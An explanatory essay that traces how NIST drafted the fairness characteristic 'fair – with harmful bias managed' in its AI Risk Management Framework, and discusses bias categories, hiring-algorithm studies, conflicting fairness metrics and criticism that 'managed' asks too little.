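# "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed": The Fairness Wording in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

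## What the phrase says and how it was drafted

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement science and technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence.

The third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems. Six of them are that a system is safe, valid and reliable, resilient and secure, transparent and accountable, interpretable and explainable, and privacy-enhanced. The seventh and last is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. It wrote that the characteristics usually involve trade-offs and rarely all apply in one setting, and that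 organizations should balance them according to how they use the system.

Most items on the framework's list are plain adjectives. The last item, "fair – with harmful bias managed," is an adjective followed by a phrase about work somebody has to do, and section 3.7 explains it. NIST settled on this wording after about a year and a half of drafting, during which both the verb and the word "harmful" changed.

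### Bias, unfairness and discrimination

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that reads a little high one day and a little low the next has random error, which averages out. NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022), Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), applies the statistical sense to AI, defining a biased system as one that behaves in a systematically inaccurate way. This definition includes errors that don't involve people, such as those of a model that always forecasts too much rain.

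Unfairness is a judgement about how a system treats people, and either it or statistical bias can occur without the other. The rain model is biased but treats nobody unfairly. A lending model might predict repayment equally well for every group and still look unfair, for instance if the applicants it turns down are poor because banks once refused credit to their whole neighborhood. NIST did not settle on a definition of fairness in section 3.7, reasoning that perceptions of it "differ among cultures and may shift depending on application".

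Discrimination, in the legal sense, is treatment that a statute forbids. US law prohibits it in fields such as employment, housing and credit, and courts distinguish two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls much harder on a protected group, without an adequate justification. A system can seem unfair to most people without breaking any law. NIST wrote in section 3.7 that bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent, so "bias" in the framework does not imply that anyone meant to discriminate.

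Machine-learning researchers use "bias" in another sense. In *Response to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Sheh, Geappen and Dieteman (2022) described inductive bias, the assumptions that let a system apply past cases to a new one, such as the assumption that similar situations call for similar decisions. They called it a vital part of machine learning. A system with no inductive bias could not generalize from its data, which is one reason to qualify "bias" with an adjective such as "harmful".

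### What Congress ordered

Congress assigned NIST the subject of fairness and bias in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and its instructions are now in the U.S. Code. NIST had two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organizations on a voluntary risk management framework. The framework had to "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness", and Congress listed twelve: "explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification, interpretability".

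The statute lists fairness and bias next to each other as separate items. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress told NIST to support standards and guidelines "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications, and it permitted work on "measures of fairness". An August 2022 amendment added a subsection on testbeds but did not change the instructions for the framework.

Bias is an odd entry in a list of aspects of trustworthiness because it is not a reason to trust a system. NIST had to add wording to turn it into a desirable property. The subsection Congress wrote on the framework contains no instruction to eliminate, mitigate or manage bias. Its nearest phrase is "mitigating risks from artificial intelligence systems", which concerns AI risks in general. Both "mitigated" and "managed" were therefore NIST's own words.

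### From "mitigated" to "managed"

An early form of the wording, already including the word "harmful", appears in the June 2021 draft of SP 1270. In it, NIST listed characteristics needed for trust in AI, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and ended the list with "that harmful biases are mitigated". This last item was a condition rather than a characteristic, so it already fitted the list badly.

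Work on the framework began on July 29, 2021 with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021). NIST listed "mitigation of unintended and/or harmful bias" among the characteristics of trustworthiness and put fairness in a second list, of principles, with transparency and accountability. Later in the request, in its questions to the public, NIST shortened the item to "mitigation of harmful bias", which left out unintended bias that does no harm.

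In the same notice, NIST defined managing a risk as identifying it, assessing it, responding to it and communicating it, and defined responding as "Avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring, or accepting risk". By this definition, mitigation is one of five possible responses, and an organization that studies a risk and knowingly accepts it has managed it. That makes "managed", the verb NIST later chose, a looser word than "mitigated". NIST gave the definition only for the purposes of the notice and applied it to risk in general, with no special rule for bias, but it is still the best evidence of what the agency understood by the verb in 2021.

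"Managing bias" became a heading in October 2021, in NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a discussion paper that sorted the proposed characteristics into classes. As its reason, NIST wrote, citing its own researchers' draft on bias, that bias cannot "be eliminated entirely" and that people should identify the harmful biases and, as far as possible, measure, manage and reduce them. A table at the back of the paper, comparing the taxonomy with other policy documents, still has the older idea, "Absence of Bias", as its entry for the same attribute. Fairness remained a guiding principle, and NIST wrote, "Arguably, absence of harmful bias is a necessary condition for fairness."

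NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 13, 2021) adds little to this history. It has no list of characteristics and mentions harmful bias only once, as an example of a risk alongside threats to safety, privacy and consumer protection, with a footnote referring to the October taxonomy. It does keep the broad notion of management, with the same five responses to risk, from avoiding it to accepting it.

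### The initial draft of March 2022

NIST released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on March 17, 2022, and the draft uses both "mitigate" and "manage" in some form. The overview lists "mitigation of harmful bias" among the characteristics that support trustworthiness, while the chapter on trustworthiness uses the heading "Managing Bias". NIST seems to have treated the two verbs as interchangeable at this point, since it was also planning a workshop for the end of the month, with its third day on "mitigating harmful bias in AI".

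That chapter described three classes. Technical characteristics, such as accuracy, were those designers control directly and can measure with standard tests. Socio-technical characteristics, including privacy, safety and managing bias, required human judgement. Guiding principles, including fairness, were broader social norms. NIST now stated the link between bias and fairness without the earlier "arguably": "Absence of harmful bias is a necessary condition for fairness."

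Taken literally, this sentence means that a system with any harmful bias left in it is not fair, however carefully its developers have worked on the problem. NIST did not consider passing a statistical test sufficient either. It wrote that even if a system satisfied demographic parity (equal rates of favorable outcomes across groups) and other measures of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". At this stage, then, NIST treated fairness as a separate standard that organizations could fail to meet even when they managed bias.

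The comments NIST published include a copy of the draft with notes by Chris McClean, who reviewed it for the technology consultancy Avanade. McClean objected that the item in the overview was not a characteristic: "mitigation of harmful bias is a pursuit. The characteristic here would be fairness." In the section on managing bias, McClean asked for a definition, and whether NIST meant biases that are unfair, unlawful or unintentional. The note gives the example of a loan algorithm that rejects people in one zip code more often than people elsewhere with virtually the same finances. McClean considered this a known flaw that needed fixing and doubted that it was a "risk", at least to the lender. Statistical testing can find this pattern, but testing alone cannot establish whether it is unfair or illegal, so a definition would have had to settle that.

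### The merger of August 2022

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated August 18, replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics. Fairness and bias, which had been in different classes, now shared the entry "Fair – and Bias Is Managed". Fairness, previously a background principle, became a characteristic on a level with safety and security. This last change matched McClean's suggestion, which may or may not have prompted it.

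In the merger, NIST dropped the word "harmful", which in March had appeared in the overview's list of characteristics and in the section on fairness. Neither the new entry nor section 4.3, which explained it, contained the word. NIST also removed the sentence that made the absence of harmful bias a necessary condition for fairness, and wrote instead that "Systems in which biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair."

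The March sentence meant that a system cannot be fair while harmful bias remains, whereas the August sentence means that reducing bias does not guarantee fairness. Both can be true, so NIST could have kept the first when it added the second. Without the March sentence, nothing in the section rules out describing a system as fair while some known and harmful bias remains in it, provided that somebody is managing the bias. NIST gave no reason in the draft for dropping the condition. One possible reason, inferred from the earlier October taxonomy, is that no system can meet the condition, so keeping it would make fairness unattainable.

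The new heading puzzled some readers. In another annotated copy that NIST published, McClean commented that "bias is managed" was not a characteristic and that "it implies an external influence that is doing the managing". A system can be safe in itself, but its bias is managed only if some person or organization keeps managing it, so the phrase describes the people around the system as much as the system.

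In *Response to the Second Draft*, Danks and Meier-Hellstern (2022), writing for two bodies that represent computing researchers, were blunter: "What is meant here? We have not seen this phrasing." They pointed out that standard terms already exist for many types of fairness and asked why NIST was not using them. They would have preferred NIST to adopt an existing set of principles, such as that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, rather than write another list.

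Other commenters did not discuss the phrase. ITI, a trade association of large technology companies, asked for terminology to be aligned with international standards in its *Response to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) Second Draft*, but did not comment on the heading. Pesner, Neschke and Soroushian, commenting for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, shortened the item to "fair" and left out bias when they listed the characteristics in *Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*. They were concerned with how anyone could tell when a system had met such a standard.

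None of these commenters asked NIST to put "harmful" back. Sheh and colleagues came closest by separating inductive bias from what they called "unwanted bias", but they wanted the framework to cover the risks of inductive bias as well. That would have widened the framework's scope, whereas "harmful" narrows it.

### Section 4.3 and section 3.7 compared

NIST published the final text in January 2023. Section 4.3 became section 3.7, and the characteristic moved from third in the list to last. NIST kept four of the fourteen sentences in the second draft with no change beyond a comma: those on the difficulty of defining fairness, where systemic bias occurs, how bias becomes ingrained in automated systems, and how bias is connected with transparency. The table shows the other substantive changes.

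| Matter | Second draft, section 4.3 | AI RMF 1.0, section 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Fair – and Bias Is Managed" | "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" |
| What fairness addresses | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" |
| Differing perceptions of fairness | No advice | New sentence: considering the differences improves risk management |
| Whether mitigation ensures fairness | Not necessarily, where "biases" are mitigated | Not necessarily, where "harmful biases" are mitigated |
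| Systems with balanced predictions that may still be unfair | Those inaccessible to people with disabilities or affected by the digital divide | Adds those that worsen "existing disparities or systemic biases" |
| Breadth of bias | No sentence | New sentence: bias is "broader than demographic balance and data representativeness" |
| Names of the three categories | Systemic, computational, human | Systemic, computational and statistical, human-cognitive |
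| What human bias affects | How people read AI output or fill in missing information | Adds how people think about a system's purposes and functions |
| Where human bias occurs | Decisions across the AI lifecycle and in use | Adds examples: design, implementation, operation and maintenance |
| Awareness of human bias | "increasing awareness does not assure control or improvement" | Cut |
| Scale of harm | "far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" | AI "can potentially increase the speed and scale of biases" |

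In the final text, "harmful" appears in the heading and in two sentences of the first paragraph. The word makes the phrase more consistent with a remark NIST had kept in both drafts, that bias is not always negative, since an organization has no reason to manage a bias that does no harm. But the second paragraph still lists three categories of AI bias "to be considered and managed", without limiting them to harmful bias. The two passages are consistent if an organization first considers all bias and then manages only the harmful part, though NIST did not state that reading or give a test for harm.

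NIST wrote in its August draft that human biases are implicit, so knowing about them does not bring them under control. This was the section's only warning that managing bias might fail. The final text describes these biases at greater length but omits the warning.

NIST also dropped a comparison between AI bias and older forms of discrimination. In August it had written that AI bias can do damage at a speed and scale far beyond that of traditional discriminatory practices. In January it wrote only that AI systems could "potentially" increase the speed and scale of biases. One public commenter had asked NIST to remove the comparison, calling the language alarmist and the claim debatable. The same commenter had proposed adding that, with proper controls, people could use AI systems to "fix" inequitable outcomes. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), at the front of the framework, contains a similar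 sentence, with "mitigate and manage" in place of "fix". NIST probably drew on the comment, given the similarity, and the new verbs match those it was using for bias.

NIST did not restore the March condition. It brought back the adjective "harmful" from the initial draft but left out the sentence in which that word had mattered most. It also did not adopt the proposals to use "fairness" alone or to borrow standard terms. The change from "and bias is managed" to "with harmful bias managed" partly addresses McClean's complaint about grammar, because the words now describe the system. They still do not specify who manages the bias. The chapter's general answer is that all the people and organizations involved with an AI system share responsibility for how they use it.

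The phrase also leaves unclear how its two halves relate. "With" may introduce a second requirement, so that a trustworthy system must both be fair and have its harmful bias managed. Or it may explain the first half, so that being fair means managing harmful bias. The sentence saying that mitigated systems are "not necessarily fair" favors the first reading, since it would make little sense if managing bias were the same as being fair.

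The *Executive Summary* has another slightly different version, which describes trustworthy systems as "fair with their harmful biases managed". This wording places the biases in the AI systems, while section 3.7 also describes bias in organizations, in the people who read a system's output and in society at large. The difference may just be loose editing, but a reader who stops at the summary would come away with a narrower idea of what an organization has to manage.

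## The case that bias can be managed but not eliminated

NIST's reason for promising to manage bias goes back to its March 2022 report, SP 1270. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022) states that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system. According to the report, bias enters through the institutions that produce the data, the choices engineers make and the people who act on the output, and a developer controls only some of these. An organization could neither deliver an unbiased system nor check that a system was unbiased, but it can promise to look for bias, measure it, reduce it, and abandon a project if too much harm remains.

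### From the 2021 draft to SP 1270

The June 2021 draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), was a little more cautious. It called developing technology with zero risk "unlikely" and set the goal of managing and reducing bias so that outcomes become more equitable. A footnote explained that "managing bias" also covered reducing or mitigating it. The draft organized its advice by stage of work (pre-design, design and development, and deployment).

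NIST took comments on the draft until September 10, 2021. The harshest published comment came from 20 civil rights and community groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Legal Aid Society of New York. They called the draft's focus on fixing the algorithm "dangerously idealistic" and argued that technical faults cause only a small fraction of the harm. Their main example was crime data. A developer can correct a skewed sample by finding a more balanced one, but the groups argued that no unbiased dataset on American policing exists. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected that the draft's glossary treated societal bias as a by-product of human cognition. He argued that sexism, for instance, is the product of a social hierarchy.

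Industry commenters also accepted that bias would remain. ITI, the technology trade association, wrote that bias cannot be removed completely and should be disclosed and assessed, and the health insurer Anthem endorsed the draft's sentence on zero risk. The civil rights groups started from a similar premise but argued that if nobody can make a system just, developers should first ask whether to build it. Schwartz and colleagues took a narrower version of this position in SP 1270, writing that the goal for systems based on pseudoscience or spurious correlations should be to reject the development outright rather than to make it free of bias.

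SP 1270 groups biases into three broad categories, whereas the draft listed them alphabetically. When NIST announced it, lead author Reva Schwartz said the main change was a new emphasis on the societal context in which people use AI, which comments from a wide range of people had stressed. NIST calls this approach "socio-technical", meaning it treats the software and the people and institutions around it as one system. The draft had already recommended looking at AI within its social setting, so the comments probably strengthened this idea rather than introduced it. In the same announcement, NIST still described its work as building trust that AI systems are "free from bias".

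The broader definition of bias makes it easier to defend the claim that the risk of bias cannot be reduced to zero, partly because more things count as bias. An engineer can sometimes eliminate one measured gap between two groups, but nobody can eliminate all bias when it includes the practices of every institution involved with a system.

### Systemic bias

A retailer might use software to screen applicants for store jobs. The software learns from the records of current staff and scores each applicant, and recruiters see the scores and decide whom to interview. Its inputs include how long the applicant's last job lasted and how far the applicant lives from the store, two of the hiring inputs that Schwartz and colleagues discuss.

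Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and practices that favor some social groups over others, and it can be present before anyone writes code. Distance from the stores may well predict who will quit over a long commute, but it also counts against everyone in neighborhoods far away, and where people live often follows from decades of housing policy. Length of employment counts against people who lost jobs because they had no reliable transport. The retailer's managers can cause this without disliking anybody, just by following the usual rules.

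Better data would not solve the problem. Collecting more records from distant neighborhoods would make the retailer's sample more representative, but the commutes would be just as long. Deleting race from the records would not help much either, because a model can infer it from a zip code.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of deployed hiring software. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random profiles in its database, so applicants scored well if they resembled people the employer had already hired. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from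 December 2018 to December 2022.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, a guideline US agencies use to spot adverse impact. Under the rule, an employer's process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. The researchers also required the difference to be statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when positions were examined separately, about 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to debias every model and the games did not explicitly include demographic information.

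The researchers also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied to a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

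This second result better illustrates systemic bias. It arises because many employers buy from one vendor, and no employer could find it by inspecting its own data. The racial gaps are harder to categorize. Bommasani and colleagues did not trace them to training on current employees, nor did they test whether the games predict job performance. Only about 40% of applicants had reported their race.

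### Computational and statistical bias

Computational and statistical bias is systematic error in the data or the algorithm, and it can occur without anyone being prejudiced. It is the kind of bias that better data helps most to reduce. If most of the retailer's past employees worked in suburban stores, its model may misjudge applicants in the city. Engineers can add to the error when they fill gaps in work histories with typical values, or when they choose the model with the best overall accuracy. A small group has little effect on overall accuracy, so the model they choose may still do badly on that group.

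Errors can also come from the goal the software pursues. Schwartz and colleagues describe a field test in which researchers placed a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertising system minimized cost, and showing the advertisement to women cost more because other advertisers were competing to reach them, so over 20% more men than women saw it. If the retailer advertised its jobs through such a system, it could lose female applicants before its own model scored anyone, and correcting its staff records would not recover them.

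More recent tools use language models. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how three of these models rank résumés. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate work histories for 16 occupations, picked ones of similar quality, and added names and club memberships that signaled the candidate's race. The models turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers. The researchers ranked the résumés by how closely their numbers matched the job's, then counted who was in the top 10%. The models favored White candidates over Black candidates about 83% of the time, for high-status and low-status jobs alike, where equal treatment would give 50%. They favored White candidates over Hispanic candidates 61% of the time for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status ones.

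The method came from an earlier study. The University of Washington reported that the three models in that study favored white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The models in the 2025 study were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for the products employers buy now.

Removing names from the résumés would leave the clubs, and the associations are in the model anyway. Schwartz and colleagues warned that bias can survive deliberate attempts to remove it from training text, because the connections between words are so complex. Developers can also change how a model trains or adjust its output afterwards. In US lending and employment, though, many of these techniques use people's demographic group, which may count as disparate treatment, so the retailer might be sued for the way it reduced bias.

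### Human-cognitive bias

The last category concerns how people think about a system and interpret its output. A recruiter at the retailer who sees a score of 0.82 next to a name may treat it as a measurement and let it influence how they read the rest of the résumé. The managers made a similar judgement much earlier, when they decided that software could measure "suitability". Such shortcuts are a normal part of thinking and don't require hostility to any group.

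Wilson and colleagues tested the recruiter's part in an experiment, analyzing the choices of 528 people in the United States found through a paid survey platform. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other. The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased (at the rates the researchers had measured in real models) or completely one-sided.

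Without recommendations, participants favored White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time, and neutral recommendations made almost no difference. Moderately biased recommendations moved the figure to 75% or 25%, depending on the direction of the bias, which was very close to the simulated AI's own bias. One-sided recommendations moved it to 90% or 9%. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. In an exploratory analysis, neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices. This fits NIST's point that this kind of bias can occur without prejudice.

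The experiment was limited because most participants were not professional recruiters, nobody got or lost a job, and all the candidates were men. One result also counts against NIST's argument. Neutral recommendations led to even-handed choices, so if the retailer could make its software neutral, recruiters like these participants would not reintroduce the bias. But the retailer cannot safely leave the bias in the software and count on recruiters to catch it. Schwartz and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, writing that relying on professionals downstream to govern automated processes "is not a viable approach".

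Human judgement can still help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching alone, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but recruiters have to form a view when they search for candidates and can simply agree when they are given a recommendation. Employers can arrange the work with that in mind, which would manage the bias without eliminating it.

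### When fairness measures conflict

Even if the retailer had dealt with all three categories of bias, it would still have to decide which measure of fairness its software should satisfy, and some measures are incompatible with each other.

In a hypothetical example, software screens two groups of 1,000 job applicants each. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. In both groups, 80% of the people the software selects are qualified, and it misses 20% of the qualified people.

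| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified applicants missed | 100 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| All applicants selected | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

By two measures the software treats the groups identically. By a third it does not, because an unqualified applicant in group A is four times as likely to get through as one in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this in 2017, in work on software that predicts reoffending:

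FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified people the software fails to select. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people it selects.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the software correctly selects p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For each correct selection, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one wrong selection for every four correct ones at 80% precision. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the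 software makes no wrong selections or finds no qualified people.

The retailer could equalize the false positive rates, but then either precision or the share of qualified people missed would differ between the groups. If it raised group B's rate to 20% while still missing a fifth of the qualified people, it would select 160 unqualified applicants along with the 160 qualified ones, and precision in group B would fall to 50%. If it lowered group A's rate to 5% while keeping that group's precision unchanged, it would miss 400 of the 500 qualified people there.

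The software also fails the four-fifths rule, because it selects group B at 40% of group A's rate. Perfect software would fail it too, since it would select exactly the 50% of group A and the 20% of group B who are qualified.

Schwartz and colleagues described a related conflict in SP 1270. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be qualified. It is balanced if the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unqualified people. Except in special cases, no score can be both. They added that developers can reduce bias while keeping good performance, and the identity partly supports this. If precision in the example rose to 95%, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to about 4% and 1%, which is a much smaller gap.

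The arithmetic is a different claim from NIST's, though people easily confuse the two. It applies whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, even to a system with none of NIST's three kinds of bias. It means that somebody has to choose which measures to equalize, but it doesn't show that bias is impossible to eliminate. NIST's claim is about the number of places where bias gets in, and it would hold even if both groups had the same base rate and the measures no longer conflicted. It rests on a literature review and on experience, so it is less certain than a mathematical identity.

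The two claims are connected through the base rate, which is a fixed input to the arithmetic. If the retailer's managers gave group B's workers the worst shifts and then rated them lower for poor sales, group B's 20% base rate partly reflects systemic bias. A fairer measure of who is qualified might bring the two groups' base rates closer together and reduce the conflict.

### Why balanced predictions may still be unfair

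In section 3.7, NIST warned that systems whose harmful biases have been mitigated are "not necessarily fair", and gave disability access and the digital divide as examples. Comparing predictions across groups can miss the people these problems affect. Suppose the retailer adds an online game to its application. A blind applicant whose screen reader cannot interpret the game never gets a score. Someone whose only connection is a phone with a small data allowance may give up halfway. Neither counts as a rejection, so the retailer could report equal selection rates for every group while excluding both. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications before their analysis, an ordinary step in cleaning data, so their figures leave out any applicants who could not finish the games.

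Other applicants with disabilities will finish the game but score badly because of its format, even though they could do the job. This is known as "screen out" in US disability law, and Schwartz and colleagues noted that closing the gaps between groups does not necessarily prevent it. The Americans with Disabilities Act can require an employer to change its process for one person. The blind applicant needs another way to apply, which the retailer cannot provide by adjusting its model's predictions.

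## The case that "managed" asks too little, and what other frameworks say

The retailer could follow NIST's advice closely and still exclude the blind applicant. Critics of the word "managed" worry more broadly that an organization can describe its bias as managed without reaching any stated level of fairness.

Suppose two companies run the same speech-recognition software on customer calls, and it mishears 6% of words from one group of speakers and 12% from another. The first company had decided to accept a gap of up to 3 percentage points, so it has to fix the software or stop using it. The second had decided to accept up to 10 points, so it changes nothing. Both measured the gap, compared it with their own limit and kept a record, and both could say they manage harmful bias.

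### What the framework leaves to the organization

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* supports much of this objection. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Organizations should follow any limits that laws, regulators or their industry have already set, and where none exist, they should "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST also left the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment. It allowed organizations to select among the framework's outcomes, so a company could skip the one on fairness and still say that it uses the AI RMF.

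NIST did set one limit. Where a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harms are already occurring, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner". In the August 2022 draft, the halt lasted until the risks could be "sufficiently mitigated". In the final text, NIST replaced "mitigated" with "managed", as it had for bias. "Sufficiently" probably rules out just accepting a severe harm, but NIST did not say how bad a bias must be to trigger the halt.

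NIST reasoned that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources. This is a good argument against requiring zero risk, but it doesn't explain why the framework sets no minimum standard. A better explanation is that Congress asked for a voluntary framework and NIST is not a regulator, so it could not have imposed a duty on anyone. It could still have advised organizations to publish the limits they chose.

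### What commenters asked for

In its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that companies lack the incentive to comply. It called it unrealistic to expect them, under a voluntary framework, to decide whether to seek profit from a tool they had already invested in. Without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, it argued, companies would keep choosing profit and other people would bear the harm. NIST partly conceded this in both the August draft and the final text, where it wrote that use of the AI RMF alone will not provide the right incentives.

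The ACLU wanted affected communities to be decision-makers in AI projects. It also wanted people to be able to opt out of an algorithmic evaluation without penalty, correct wrong information and contest decisions. It said organizations should publicly list the conditions under which they would abandon a system. NIST's draft gave affected people a "consultative role". NIST dropped that phrase from the final text but wrote that these people inform the framework's main audience, so others still make the decisions.

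One of the ACLU's examples shows how an organization could manage the wrong bias. Some US hospitals decided who needed extra care by using software that predicted patients' health care costs. Black patients had less access to care and less money to spend on it, so the software predicted lower costs for them than for equally sick White patients. A hospital could have checked that the cost predictions were about as accurate for both groups and recorded that it had found no problem, even though the harm came from treating cost as a measure of need.

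Axelrod, Stern and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, asked NIST to name the people at risk. The four worked at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, but wrote in their own names. They said the March 2022 draft "feels intentionally vague" because it did not mention race, gender or any other protected attribute. They also asked for strong guidance on how organizations could enforce the framework on themselves. Section 3.7 of the final framework mentions people with disabilities but not race or gender. Listing groups would make it harder for an organization to test only those for which its results look good, though it would not set a level of fairness.

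The same researchers noted that a business and a person of color applying for a loan face very different harms from the same system. This is a problem for any framework that lets organizations set their own risk tolerance, because the lender decides how much error is acceptable while the applicant suffers most of the consequences.

Other commenters were comfortable with NIST's flexibility. *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), by researchers at UC Berkeley, accepted that risk tolerance depends on context but objected to a narrower change. NIST had previously advised organizations to measure and respond to all the risks they listed, but now mentioned only "the most significant risks". The response argued that organizations should decide what to do about every risk they identify, because some of the smaller ones may be cheap to fix. A bias that affects a small group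 could easily rank low on a company's list. NIST partly met this request in the final text by advising organizations to start measuring with the most significant risks and document any they will not measure.

### MEASURE 2.11 and the Playbook

NIST's best answer to these critics is in the framework's more practical second part. Under the outcome numbered MEASURE 2.11, organizations evaluate the fairness and bias issues they have identified and document the results. The wording is broader than in the August draft, which used the term "computational bias" that the ACLU found unclear. MEASURE 2.11 does not call for reducing the bias. That falls under another group of outcomes, MANAGE, which also allows organizations to respond to a risk by accepting it.

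NIST's online Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome, and its *Measure* page lists two dozen actions for MEASURE 2.11. An organization would begin by identifying the type of harm, such as losing a job or a loan, getting worse service, or being stereotyped. It would then work out which groups might suffer that harm, including people who belong to more than one group. It would measure the harm using a general metric where one fits, such as equal selection rates or equal error rates, and other metrics designed with the affected communities.

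NIST also suggested checking for problems that a single metric would miss, such as inputs that stand in for a demographic group (zip codes, for example) or a system that screens out people with disabilities. Other suggestions were to define "acceptable levels of difference" between groups, decide what to do if the system exceeds them, and monitor the system in use.

This program is much more demanding than the word "managed" implies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had joined the harsh comment on NIST's 2021 draft, wrote in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* that the MEASURE function calls for regular testing of fairness. But all the actions are optional, and NIST gave no figure for an acceptable difference. Each organization sets its own, considering its policies, "business requirements", the law and ethical standards. Both speech-recognition companies could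 therefore cite the Playbook to support their limits.

### Harmful bias in generative AI

In July 2024, NIST published a supplement known as the Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024), which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" as one of twelve risks and, unlike section 3.7, names race, gender and disability. Its examples include image generators that show too few women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of doctors or judges, and language models that work less well in some languages and dialects.

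Homogenization means that a system's outputs are too uniform. NIST warned that it can spread from a widely used model to the products built on it, much as one vendor's hiring models affected applicants to many employers. It can also get worse when developers train models on too much AI-generated material, because uncommon examples disappear. For MEASURE 2.11, the profile suggests testing models with standard sets of questions about stereotypes and checking how much of the training data is synthetic.

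A footnote in the profile explains why "harmful" is hard to define. Harm means making someone worse off than in some baseline, and NIST acknowledged that people disagree about the right baseline when the problem is a gap between groups. For its own examples, it chose cases where people end up worse off than they would have been without an AI system.

That baseline is clear but easy to meet. Suppose the retailer's recruiters used to select one group at 60% of another group's rate, and software raises this to 70%. The software has helped the group compared with no AI, but the group is still at a disadvantage compared with equal selection rates. NIST used its baseline only to pick uncontroversial examples, so the profile doesn't establish whether an organization should count such a gap as harmful bias.

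### What an outside reviewer could check

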